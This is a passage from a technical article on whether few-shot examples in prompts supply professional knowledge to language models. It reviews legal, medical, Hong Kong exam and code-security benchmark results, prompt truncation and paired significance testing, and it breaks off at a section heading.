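# Few-shot examples as a way to give language models professional knowledge: why the gains are unstable and sometimes reverse

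## Few-shot prompting and its use for supplying professional knowledge

In few-shot prompting, the user writes a few solved examples, each a question with its answer, into a language model's prompt before the real question. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. The examples do not change the model itself, but its answer usually follows their pattern. Practitioners use the method to get answers in a fixed wording or layout, and many also hope it will make a general model perform like a specialist in law, medicine or finance. That hope is open to doubt, because examples raise some models' scores on professional tests and lower others'.

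Researchers also call an example a shot, a demonstration or an exemplar. A prompt without examples is zero-shot, a prompt with roughly one to ten is few-shot, and a prompt with dozens to thousands is many-shot.

### One question, with and without examples

Suppose a law firm wants a model to name the offence in short accounts of crimes. The zero-shot prompt holds an instruction and the case:

```
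Name the offence that the facts describe. Choose from theft, robbery, burglary and fraud.

Facts: A man climbed through the window of a closed shop at night and took cash from the till.
Offence:
```

The few-shot prompt puts three solved cases between the two:

```
Name the offence that the facts describe. Choose from theft, robbery, burglary and fraud.

Facts: A dealer sold a watch as genuine, knowing that it was a copy.
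Offence: fraud

Facts: A woman took a phone from a café table while its owner was at the counter.
Offence: theft

Facts: Two men threatened a cyclist with a knife and rode away on the bicycle.
Offence: robbery

Facts: A man climbed through the window of a closed shop at night and took cash from the till.
Offence:
```

The bare prompt is 34 words long and the prompt with examples is 86, about two and a half times as long. Developers measure length in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each of which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so the bare prompt has about 45 tokens and the longer one about 115. This ratio is approximate and differs in other languages.

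Seventy extra tokens hardly matter, but real case files are longer than a sentence. At 600 words each, three solved cases and a new one would come to 2,400 words, or 3,200 tokens. Whether they fit depends on the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, too small for this prompt. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for a 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and the same prompt would fill about 0.3 percent of it. When a prompt exceeds the limit, the software running the test may cut part of it, which is called truncation. The missing part may be an example or a piece of the question itself.

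Brown, Mann and colleagues made few-shot prompting widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They gave the model as many examples as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100, and compared its scores with those from one example and from none (zero-shot). Across 42 benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with known answers, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

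Brown and colleagues called the effect in-context learning, meaning that a model adapts to material in its prompt with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts (175 billion of them in GPT-3). In a footnote, they left open whether the model acquires a new task from the examples or only recognises a pattern it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, cautions that practitioners often use the term as if the task were new to the model. Later researchers call the two possibilities task learning and task recognition. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify which familiar task the user wants, and in what format. In task learning, it acquires from them a rule it did not have, such as a firm's private scheme for coding its files. The three crimes above certainly show the model that the answer should be one lower-case word,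 but it is much less clear that they teach it the difference between theft and robbery.

How much a model needs such examples depends partly on its training. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of ordinary documents. Given the bare prompt, it may name the offence and then invent further cases, because a document of this kind might continue that way. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, base models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. A chat model is a base model that its developers have trained further to do both, partly with human rankings of its answers. A reasoning model has had additional training to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning also takes up room in the context window. The distinction between chat and reasoning models has become less sharp, since the amount of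 reasoning can now be a setting. GPT-6 Astra, for example, offers five levels of reasoning effort.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

None of the three solved crimes is a burglary, so a model that answers the fourth correctly must have learned about burglary in training. Knowledge stored in the weights, which a model learned in training and can recall without help, is called parametric knowledge. Contextual knowledge is what the user supplies in the prompt. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how closely models keep to supplied text, counts output as contextual if it follows from that text and as parametric otherwise.

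The division between knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt matters in professional work because rules change while the weights stay fixed. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, so a judgment handed down in June can reach it only through the prompt. Correcting the weights requires costly retraining. But the model may not apply a new rule even when the prompt includes it. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. An amended statute is likely to create this conflict because the model probably learned the old version.

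*Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models recall facts from the prompt and from their weights. The researchers made up words, so that no model could know them from training, and attached facts to them in sets of 50 examples. In one condition the examples stayed in the prompt. In another, the researchers used them to make 2 or 20 quick updates to the weights and then removed them. When asked for one of the facts, all four models tested answered 300 out of 300 questions correctly from the prompt, but none got more than 5 percent right after the updates. The models were small and the updates brief, so the result doesn't show what thorough retraining would achieve. A more important limit here is that the prompt contained the fact each question asked for, whereas a solved criminal case rarely contains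 the answer to the next one.

Supplying a model with facts or rules that it lacks goes by the name of knowledge injection. There are three main routes:

- Examples: solved cases in the prompt, as above.
- Reference text: the material that a human would look up, such as the statutory definition of burglary, placed in the prompt before the question. Often a search program picks the passages, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG.
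- Further training, or fine-tuning: new adjustments to the weights, using either plain specialist text or question-answer pairs.

These routes overlap. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses question-answer pairs (*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, 2026), so a firm could put the same solved cases into a prompt or a training run. Examples can also serve as reference text. An example answer such as "burglary, because he entered a building as a trespasser and stole" states a rule that the model could apply to the next case.

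Surveys classify the methods differently, partly in whether they treat prompting as a source of new knowledge. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four approaches: training the model itself, training small added modules called adapters, retrieving outside text, and prompt optimisation, which relies on careful wording alone. Examples without reference text fit best under prompt optimisation, which Song and colleagues write "primarily activates pre-existing knowledge". *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) instead treats in-context learning as a way of injecting new knowledge, alongside continued training and the direct editing of facts in the weights, but the in-context method it examines is retrieval, which supplies reference text. Neither classification gives much support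 to the idea that a few solved cases, with no rule stated, will supply law that a model never learned.

### Why professions turn to examples

Few-shot prompting is attractive mostly because it needs only a few labelled examples. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands for each task, according to Brown and colleagues, and in a profession only experts can write the labels. Li, Ai and colleagues (2024), who built the Chinese legal benchmark *LexEval*, paid legal experts 70 cents for each approved question, or $4,375 for 6,250 questions. At that rate, three examples cost $2.10 and a training set of 100,000 costs $70,000. Seventy cents is very little for a lawyer's time, and the gap would be proportionally wider at a higher rate.

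Speed matters as much as cost. Anthropic's introduction to prompting notes that fine-tuning can take hours or days, while a changed prompt takes effect almost immediately. It adds that prompts usually still work when the provider updates the model, whereas a fine-tuned version may need retraining, and that anyone can read a prompt and see exactly what information the model received. A partner who notices that an example relies on a repealed provision can replace the example that afternoon without an engineer's help.

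Fine-tuning is becoming harder to obtain for users of the big commercial models. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its API. Firms that run a model with downloadable weights can still train it themselves, but most others can now adapt a model only through the prompt.

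The hope that solved cases will pass on expertise goes further than the advice of the companies that sell the models. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says users often use examples to control the formatting, phrasing and scope of answers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends them above all for format, tone and structure, though it also says a few well-made ones improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests a prompt layout with separate sections for examples and context, and puts private data and anything else outside the model's training in the context section.

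### Reversals, and what people disagree about

A reversal occurs when a model scores lower with few-shot examples than it does zero-shot on the same questions. Its size is best given in percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small Chinese chat model, averaged 44.8 percent on the LexEval benchmark without examples and 42.9 percent with three, a drop of 1.9 percentage points, or 4.2 percent of its original score. GPT-4 improved with examples on the same benchmark.

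A drop of 1.9 points may not be a real effect. Anthropic warns that identical prompts can produce different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Li and colleagues also tested only one set of examples, in one order, for each task, and a different set might have raised the score instead. Evidence for a reversal should show that it still appears when the test is rerun and when the examples are changed.

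If they do survive, the cause is disputed. Li and colleagues speculated that the examples had made the input too long for certain models to understand. Google Cloud instead warns that models may pick up unintended patterns from the content of examples or fit their answers too closely to it. The burglary prompt may contain such a pattern, since its solved cases use every label on the list except the correct one. If length is the cause, other text of the same length should do as much damage, whereas better examples of the same length should repair the damage if content is the cause.

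Li and colleagues concluded that in-context learning "may not be an ideal way to inject legal knowledge". Yet examples can improve scores even on tests of pure recall. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples and 71.2 percent with many. The examples were other trivia questions, so they probably helped the model use knowledge already in its weights rather than supplying the missing facts. That might be enough for a lawyer if the weights already contain the relevant law.

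The evidence also conflicts on whether examples help more as models improve. In the GPT-3 experiments, the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores often widened as models grew. Reasoning models seem to break this pattern. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises trying them without examples first, because they often do not need any and because examples that diverge from the instructions may make results worse. In the *Lost-in-the-Later* study, reasoning models drew less on the supplied text than any other models tested, which is a drawback when the user is trying to teach the model something through the prompt.

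## Professional benchmarks in which examples helped some models and hurt others

Examples helped some models and hurt others on LexEval, a benchmark of 14,150 questions on Chinese law in 23 tasks. Li and colleagues gave 38 models, 29 general and 9 trained specifically for law, the same questions with and without examples.

### How LexEval compared the two prompts

The tasks cover six levels of ability: recalling statutes, understanding documents, drawing inferences, telling similar cases apart, writing legal text and judging ethical questions. Eleven tasks come from existing datasets and two from China's national exam for legal practice. Eighteen legal experts who had passed that exam wrote the other ten.

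Nineteen tasks are multiple choice and are scored by the percentage of correct answers. The four writing tasks are scored with Rouge-L, which measures how much wording a model's text shares, in the same order, with a reference text. A model's average is the plain mean of its 23 task scores, so the reading comprehension task, with 100 questions, counts as much as the tasks with 1,000.

For the few-shot runs, Li and colleagues wrote three examples per task and gave the same three to every model. They set the temperature to 0 and cut the middle out of any prompt that exceeded a model's limit. Their main few-shot tables list the ten models with the highest averages:

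| Model | No examples | Three examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.4 | 53.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 48.6 | 49.9 | +1.3 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 44.8 | 42.9 | −1.9 |
| ChatGPT | 39.6 | 40.9 | +1.3 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 36.9 | 39.7 | +2.8 |
| ChatGLM3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | +0.4 |
| Baichuan-13B-base | 31.3 | 34.2 | +2.9 |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 36.4 | 33.5 | −2.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 27.3 or less | 32.6 | +5.3 or more |
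| ChatGLM2 | 29.9 | 32.0 | +2.1 |

(LLaMA-2-13B-Chat is missing from the main zero-shot tables, which stop at fifteenth place and 27.3 points.)

Eight models scored higher with examples and two scored lower. This count probably overstates the benefit of examples, since a model they hurt badly would have dropped out of the top ten. Two legal models, Fuzi-Mingcha and ChatLaw-33B, ranked ninth and tenth without examples and do not appear in the few-shot list, so they must have gained about two points at most, or lost ground.

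Adding examples reversed the ranking of the two Baichuan models, one of which is the chat version of the other. The chat model led the base model by 5.1 points without examples but trailed it by 0.7 points with them.

### Large swings behind small averages

Changes of one to three points look modest, but they are the remainder of much larger gains and losses that mostly cancel out. Qwen-14B-Chat gained 33.3 points on penalty prediction, in which the model reads the facts of a criminal case and picks a sentence from five ranges. It lost 21.6 points on cause prediction, in which it picks the type of case, and 21.9 on summarising court documents. The net effect on its average was 1.3 points. Five tasks show how widely the same three examples could differ in effect from one model to the next (changes in points):

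| Task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Qwen-14B-Chat | Qwen-7B-Chat | InternLM-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal element recognition | +17.0 | +28.6 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +22.6 |
| Named-entity recognition | +1.8 | −23.0 | −3.6 | −42.8 | +31.6 |
| Cause prediction | −0.6 | −0.9 | −21.6 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Penalty prediction | −0.6 | +1.3 | +33.3 | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Summary generation | −2.6 | −5.6 | −21.9 | −3.7 | −2.9 |

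In LexEval's named-entity recognition task, the model chooses the option that correctly extracts details such as suspects, victims and sums of money from a legal text. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 92.0 percent on it without examples and 49.2 percent with them. This drop accounts for 42.8 of the 43.8 points the model lost in total across the 23 tasks, and its average over the other 22 hardly changed. The best-known reversal in LexEval therefore comes from one model's collapse on one task. A lack of legal knowledge cannot be the reason, because the model had almost mastered the task without examples.

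The gains are just as concentrated. GPT-4 scored lower with examples on 12 of the 23 tasks. Its average rose because of two others, legal element recognition and relation extraction, where it gained 17.0 and 19.4 points. Without those two, its average falls by 0.3 points. InternLM-7B-Chat's whole gain comes from three tasks, and Qwen-14B-Chat's comes from penalty prediction alone. Every question in that task has the same five ranges, so Qwen-14B-Chat's jump from 27.9 to 61.2 percent could come as easily from choosing one range more often as from better judgment about sentencing.

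Baichuan-13B-Chat's drop in score is better evidence of a general effect than the other model's, because it lost points on 14 tasks. These losses included 20.4 points on cause prediction, 17.0 on reading comprehension and 11.1 on predicting which statutory articles apply.

In their text, Li and colleagues name Qwen-14B-Chat as a model whose performance may degrade, but their table shows its score rising from 48.6 to 49.9. They may have meant Qwen-7B-Chat, the smaller model of the same family, whose score did fall.

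Li and colleagues call the improvements "usually unstable". They give one cautious sentence each to their guess about overlong inputs and their doubt about injecting legal knowledge, and they tested neither. One result fits the guess about length. All nine models with published scores for both prompts summarised worse with examples, and the court documents in that task are long, averaging 1,809 characters. But averages that depend on one to three tasks each are weak evidence for the doubt about legal knowledge.

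### Models trained for law

LawBench, an earlier benchmark of Chinese law, gives examples a similar record but suggests a different cause. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) assembled 20 tasks and ran 51 models on them, first with the instruction and question only and then with one solved example in between. They report detailed results for the two best models in each of three groups:

| Model | Group | No examples | One example | Change |
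|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | multilingual | 52.35 | 53.85 | +1.50 |
| ChatGPT | multilingual | 42.15 | 44.52 | +2.37 |
| Qwen-Chat (7B) | Chinese | 37.00 | 38.99 | +1.99 |
| InternLM-Chat-8K (7B) | Chinese | 35.73 | 37.28 | +1.55 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | legal | 33.05 | 28.78 | −4.27 |
| ChatLaw-13B | legal | 32.76 | 32.63 | −0.13 |

Adding an example raised the scores of all four general models but of neither legal model. Fuzi-Mingcha, a small general model that its developers trained further on Chinese court documents and legal questions, lost 13 percent of its original score. Fei and colleagues hypothesise that training mainly on legal instructions had weakened the legal models' general ability to follow instructions, so they could not make use of the example.

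The hypothesis is plausible, but it has little evidence behind it. ChatLaw's drop of 0.13 points is too small to mean anything, so the only remaining evidence comes from Fuzi-Mingcha, whose results are mixed. Its score fell on 13 tasks and rose on 7, and two of its largest changes came on tasks that require finding the right statute. Its score fell from 25.2 to 3.9 when it had to list the numbers of the articles that apply to a set of criminal facts, but rose from 22.2 to 33.0 when it had to supply the article that governs a described situation. Trouble with following instructions would do more harm on the first task, because a program extracts the article numbers from the reply and the answer must therefore follow a strict form. The second task is scored by comparing the wording of the whole reply with a reference. Trouble with following instructions would not so easily explain why the model's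 score for summarising news reports fell from 54.3 to 31.4, since that task involves no such extraction.

Examples also had opposite effects on the same model in the two legal benchmarks. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter chat model gained 2.0 points from one example in LawBench and lost 1.9 points from three in LexEval. The gap is wider on named-entity recognition, which both benchmarks include. The model's score rose from 37.9 to 57.3 in LawBench, where it has to write out the entities itself, but fell from 92.0 to 49.2 in LexEval's multiple-choice version. The LawBench example may have shown the model how to lay out a list of entities, which would not help it choose between options. Summarisation scores also moved in opposite directions in the two benchmarks. In LawBench, where the news reports are under 400 words each, five of the six models summarised better with an example, and only Fuzi-Mingcha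 did worse.

So a result such as "examples hurt Qwen-7B-Chat in law" does not hold even on another test of Chinese law. Whether examples helped or hurt depended on the question format and the particular examples, as well as on the model and the subject.

### Medicine, and the number of examples

*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of examples, which neither legal benchmark did. It ran 22 models without examples on ClinicBench, a medical benchmark with 17 datasets and more than 20,000 test items. It then tested a representative selection of these models with one, three and five examples.

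The results differed by kind of task:

- In reasoning tasks, such as exam questions and choosing treatments, examples helped. One or three worked best, and five brought no further improvement.
- In generation tasks, such as summarising hospital records or writing instructions for patients, scores went on rising as the number of examples grew.
- In understanding tasks, such as finding the names of diseases in a text or classifying documents, examples lowered the scores.

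Liu and colleagues offer a reason for each result. They think five examples make a reasoning prompt hard to handle and may bring in irrelevant material. In generation tasks, they say, examples show a model which clinical details to include and what style to write in. For understanding tasks, they speculate that the diseases and drugs in the examples are often unrelated to the text in question, and that a model without the medical background cannot work out what the labels mean.

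These explanations came after the results, and ClinicBench has no experiment that separates them. The explanation about length is hard to reconcile with the generation results, because the generation tasks gained most steadily from extra examples, even though they include tasks whose source documents average about 1,700 and 3,000 words. Part of that gain may come from the metric. Liu and colleagues scored generation by Rouge-L, which rewards wording that matches a doctor's own text, so a model that imitates the style of the examples can score higher without giving better medical content.

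ClinicBench's finding on understanding tasks also conflicts with LexEval. In ClinicBench, examples hurt performance on the group of tasks that includes relation extraction, which means identifying how people or things in a text are connected. In LexEval, relation extraction was the task on which GPT-4 gained the most from examples. The conflict may be due more to the form of the question than to differences between law and medicine, because LexEval turned the task into multiple choice, while ClinicBench scores the relations that a model identifies.

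The most detailed figures on the number of examples come from an exam-style benchmark, HKMMLU. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, collected 26,698 multiple-choice questions in 66 subjects. Some subjects are professional, including Hong Kong law, pharmacology, dentistry and financial analysis, but others are as remote from professional work as local film and music. The researchers ran 20 models with every number of examples from zero to five. Six of them show the range of outcomes (percent correct):

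| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.9 | 75.2 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.7 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 47.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 52.5 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 48.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 42.1 |

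Examples barely changed most models' scores. With one example, 12 of the 20 scored lower than with none, but ten of those falls were 1.4 points or less. The exceptions varied. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat improved almost steadily, while GLM-4-9B-Chat lost three points at the first example and never recovered them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 4.7 points with one example and regained them all with two. If Cao and colleagues had tested only one example, as Fei and colleagues did, examples would have appeared to clearly hurt Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas testing only two, three or four would have suggested that they had no effect.

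The most dramatic case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose 2.0 points with one example but fell 19.3 points below its zero-example score with five. Cao and colleagues report that many of its replies with five examples were: "Sorry, I didn't understand your query. Can you provide more details?" They conclude that adding examples may lead to confusion. Those replies count as wrong answers, so the drop reflects how often the model failed to attempt the question and isn't evidence that it knew less about Hong Kong. Prompt length is an unlikely cause, since a question with its answer choices averages about 50 tokens and a prompt with five examples would be about 300. The drop also began unevenly. With four examples, the model's science and technology score had fallen from 74.3 to 57.7, while its humanities score had risen from 63.0 to 68.8. The particular examples, or how the test software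 laid them out, seem a likelier cause than a general limit on how many examples the model could take in.

Cao and colleagues also tested examples that include the reasoning leading to the answer. In science and technology, GPT-4o scored 75.0 percent with no example, 74.7 with a plain example, and 82.1 with a single example that included reasoning. Much of that gain came from the reasoning itself, since GPT-4o scored 79.7 when it was told to think step by step and given no example. Outside science and technology, an example with reasoning added only 0.4 points to its score. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that these questions depend on local facts, which a model cannot work out if it never learned them.

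The worked example sharply lowered some models' scores. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 58.7 percent when it answered directly, 49.8 percent when told to reason first, and 39.6 percent when it was also given an example of how to reason. Across all 20 models, the average was 57.0 percent for direct answers and 53.9 percent with the worked example. Showing a model an example of good reasoning was therefore not a safe choice either, even though it gave the best models their largest gains.

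### Software security

Examples also had unsteady effects on another specialist task, finding security flaws in program code. In *From Large to Mammoth*, Lin and Mohaisen (2025) tested 21 models, most of them open, in 38 configurations. They asked the models whether whole files of code, rather than short extracts, contained a vulnerability. The main test set has 280 Java files, in 140 pairs of a vulnerable file and its repaired version, and a second set has 200 files in C or C++. Lin and Mohaisen report that performance fluctuated significantly between zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and between programming languages.

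Part of that instability may come from how hard the task was. Half the files are vulnerable, so guessing is right about half the time, and some configurations did no better. If a model cannot tell the two versions of a file apart, an example can easily change how often it answers "vulnerable" without making it better at finding flaws. Because the score depends on which errors the model makes, that change could look like a gain on one set of files and a loss on another.

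Lin and Mohaisen also found that a larger context window consistently improved detection. The models' windows ranged from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, and whole source files are long, so the researchers removed comments from the code to save space. Adding another whole file as an example could take up room the model needs for the file it is checking. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) studies how to select examples, arguing that their benefit depends critically on which ones the prompt contains.

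### How old the results are

All these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, most of them several times. The models in LawBench and LexEval date mostly from 2023. The newest general model in ClinicBench is LLaMA-3-70B, from 2024, and the newest in the Hong Kong tests is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Many of the smaller models had context windows of only a few thousand tokens, so three legal cases could take up much of the window, which is no longer a problem with current models.

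Scores on LexEval have risen substantially. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with LexEval, reports averages of 72.8 for Kimi-K2-thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 71.8 for GPT-5 and 62.3 for GPT-4o. These averages are not directly comparable with the 52.4 that GPT-4 scored in 2024, because a language model now grades the four writing tasks, which were previously scored with Rouge-L. Both papers score the other 19 tasks by accuracy. The mean over those tasks, calculated from the published figures, is 58.6 percent for GPT-4 without examples, 71.5 for GPT-5 and 72.9 for Kimi-K2-thinking. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reaches 59.9, slightly above GPT-4. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-thinking are no longer the latest models of their kind, so the best current models may score higher.

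Scores improved most on recall of the law. On the three tasks that test it, GPT-4 averaged 27.8 percent, against 62.3 for GPT-5 and 63.8 for Kimi-K2-thinking. Newer models therefore have far more Chinese law in their weights and less need for examples to supply it. Scores rose much less on telling similar cases apart and proofreading legal documents, where GPT-4 averaged 37.5 percent and GPT-5 averaged 41.1.

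The *LegalOne* results also suggest how much additional training can raise scores. The team trained versions of the Qwen3 base models on roughly 100 billion tokens of text, about 60 percent of it legal, followed by worked legal reasoning and practice with automatic feedback. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.2 on LexEval, 11.1 points above the standard Qwen3-8B. In the 2024 experiments, no model with published scores both with and without examples gained more than 2.9 points from three examples. This is only a rough comparison because the models differ, and that much training costs vastly more than writing three examples, but the two methods seem to add different things.

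LegalOne's main results give one score per model, without separate scores for prompts with and without examples. They show that current models know more law than those of 2023, but not whether three solved cases would still help some of them and hurt others.

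## How much of the reported change is measurement error

A model's score can change when examples are added even if its understanding of the law doesn't. The test software may have cut off part of the prompt, the scoring program may have misread a correct reply, or a few answers may have changed by chance. Three other examples might also have given a different result. These explanations account for much of the reported change on legal tests, but not for some of the largest changes.

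### Prompts that the software cuts short

What a model loses to truncation depends on where the software cuts, since a few-shot prompt usually has the instruction first, the examples next and the real question last:

| Where the software cuts | Where testers use this rule | What an over-long prompt loses first |
|---|---|---|
| The end (right truncation) | LawBench | The end of the real question |
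| The middle | LexEval | The examples, and then parts of the question |
| The start (left truncation) | Standard lm-evaluation-harness | The instruction |

Fei and colleagues capped LawBench prompts at 2,048 tokens and cut longer ones from the right. This keeps the example but removes the end of the real question, including any closing cue such as "Offence:". One LawBench task asks for a prison term and gives the relevant statute at the end of the question, to test whether the statute helps. Truncation removes the statute first.

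Such cuts were rare, however. *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the benchmark paper, reports that adding an example raised the number of prompts over the limit from 82 to 89, out of roughly 10,000. On the task of listing the applicable articles, where Fuzi-Mingcha's score collapsed, the count was 14 in both conditions. The paper gives one count per task although models split Chinese text into tokens differently, so some models may have had more text cut off than others. Even so, truncation cannot explain much of the change in LawBench scores.

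Truncation is a more likely source of error in LexEval, which cuts long prompts from the middle because the two ends may hold crucial information. Suppose a model accepts 4,096 tokens, and three examples and a question run to 1,500 tokens each. The software keeps 2,048 tokens from each end of the 6,000, so the model receives the first example, the beginning of the second, the end of the third and the whole question. That is a reasonable compromise. But if each case is 4,000 tokens long, the few-shot prompt keeps only the first half of the first example and the second half of the question. The zero-shot prompt would have held the entire question, so adding the examples would remove half of the case the model had to judge.

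Questions in one LexEval task, identifying similar cases, average 4,502 characters, which Li and colleagues note is more than some models can accept. Of the nine models scored on this task both with and without examples, six did worse with examples and three did better. Truncation may have contributed, but we would need a count of the truncated prompts, like the one for LawBench, to know.

Truncation is an unlikely cause of LexEval's largest reversal, Qwen-7B-Chat's collapse on named-entity recognition. Questions in that task average 610 characters, so a prompt with three examples of similar length would be about 2,400 characters long. The same model lost only 1.1 points on cause prediction, where questions average 1,003 characters, and gained 3.8 on similar cases. If the software had been truncating prompts, scores on the longer tasks should have dropped first.

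The standard lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, shortens an overlong prompt by cutting from the start, which can delete the instruction. DCGM's *lm-evaluation-harness*, a copy modified for a Czech benchmark, removes examples first because its developers had evidence that losing the instruction lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is probably the safest rule for the model, but it can mislead readers, since a score labelled "three-shot" may come partly from prompts with one example or none.

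Truncation removes part of the prompt before the model receives it, so it is a different problem from a model failing to use a long prompt it has received in full. Raising the software's length limit fixes truncation without changing the model, provided the model's context window is large enough. Current models have far larger windows than older ones, so truncation should now occur only where testers keep an old, low limit.

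### Chance and the paired test

On LexEval's 100-question reading comprehension task, GPT-4 scored 94 without examples and 95 with them, a difference of one question. That difference raised GPT-4's average across the 23 tasks by about 0.04 points.

The right way to judge such changes uses the fact that the model answered the same questions twice. Most answers do not change between the two runs, and these carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains in setting out the method, McNemar's test. Only two counts matter. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only with examples, and c the number that it gets right only without them. The test statistic is

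z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If examples made no difference, each flipped answer would be equally likely to flip either way. The difference b − c would then have a standard deviation of √(b + c), and z is the number of standard deviations between b − c and zero. By chance, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the square of z.

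Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly without examples and 315 with them, a rise from 60 to 63 percent. That rise could come about in different ways:

| | Few answers flip | Many answers flip |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with examples (b) | 35 | 75 |
| Right only without examples (c) | 20 | 60 |
| Net gain | 15 | 15 |
| z | 2.02 | 1.29 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | 0.04 | 0.20 |

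The gain of three points is fairly convincing if 55 answers flipped and weak if 135 did. Even with 55 flips, the result is fragile. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence* applies a common correction that subtracts one from the difference between b and c, which would lower z to 1.89 and raise the probability to about 0.06. For small counts, *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish model, calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly. By that method, GPT-4's one-question gain in reading has a probability of 1, because any other outcome would have been at least as surprising.

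Two runs on the same test items should be compared with a paired test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, describes an unpaired test on such data as invalid and less powerful. With 1,001 documents, its paired comparisons could detect differences of about 1.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and prompts.

LexEval doesn't publish b and c, but its scores limit what they can be. Qwen-7B-Chat answered 460 of the 500 named-entity questions correctly without examples and 246 with them. Only 40 answers were wrong without examples, so at most 40 can have improved, and z must lie between −12.5 and −14.6. Chance cannot explain a drop that large. Nor can it explain GPT-4's gain of 17.0 points on legal element recognition, where z is at least 7.9. But GPT-4's six-point loss on 500 questions of multi-step legal reasoning could have a z anywhere from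 −1.7 to −5.5, so we can't tell from the published percentages whether that loss is noise.

Averages over many tasks vary less by chance. The standard error of the change in LexEval's 23-task average is about 0.45 points if examples flip a fifth of the answers on each task, and about 0.6 if they flip two fifths. By this rough estimate, ChatGLM3's gain of 0.4 points is indistinguishable from zero, but Qwen-7B-Chat's loss of 1.9 points is harder to attribute to chance in the choice of questions.

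Models also vary from run to run. In LawBench, Fei and colleagues first ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7 and later repeated the test at 0. The averages over the 20 tasks were:

| Model | Temperature | No examples | One example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 42.15 | 44.52 | +2.4 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 43.96 | 45.60 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.7 | 52.35 | 53.85 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 53.09 | 54.46 | +1.4 |

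Both gains persisted in the rerun, which is evidence that one example helped these models. But ChatGPT's score without examples rose 1.8 points between the runs, about as much as adding one example raised it.

Some gains on single tasks shrank or disappeared in a second run. On identifying the main point of dispute in a case, ChatGPT gained 8.2 points from the example in the first run but only 1.6 in the second, and GPT-4 went from a gain of 4.4 to a loss of 0.2. The first run probably compared scores from two slightly different tests. Its zero-shot scores on this task correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 485 questions, while its scores with an example correspond to whole numbers out of 500. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LawBench*, a public collection of the models' individual answers, also notes that the zero-shot answers to this task came from an older ordering of the file.

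The same collection would let anyone run the paired test on existing data, because it covers 51 models answering 2,995 questions across six LawBench tasks, both with and without an example.

### Three examples are one draw

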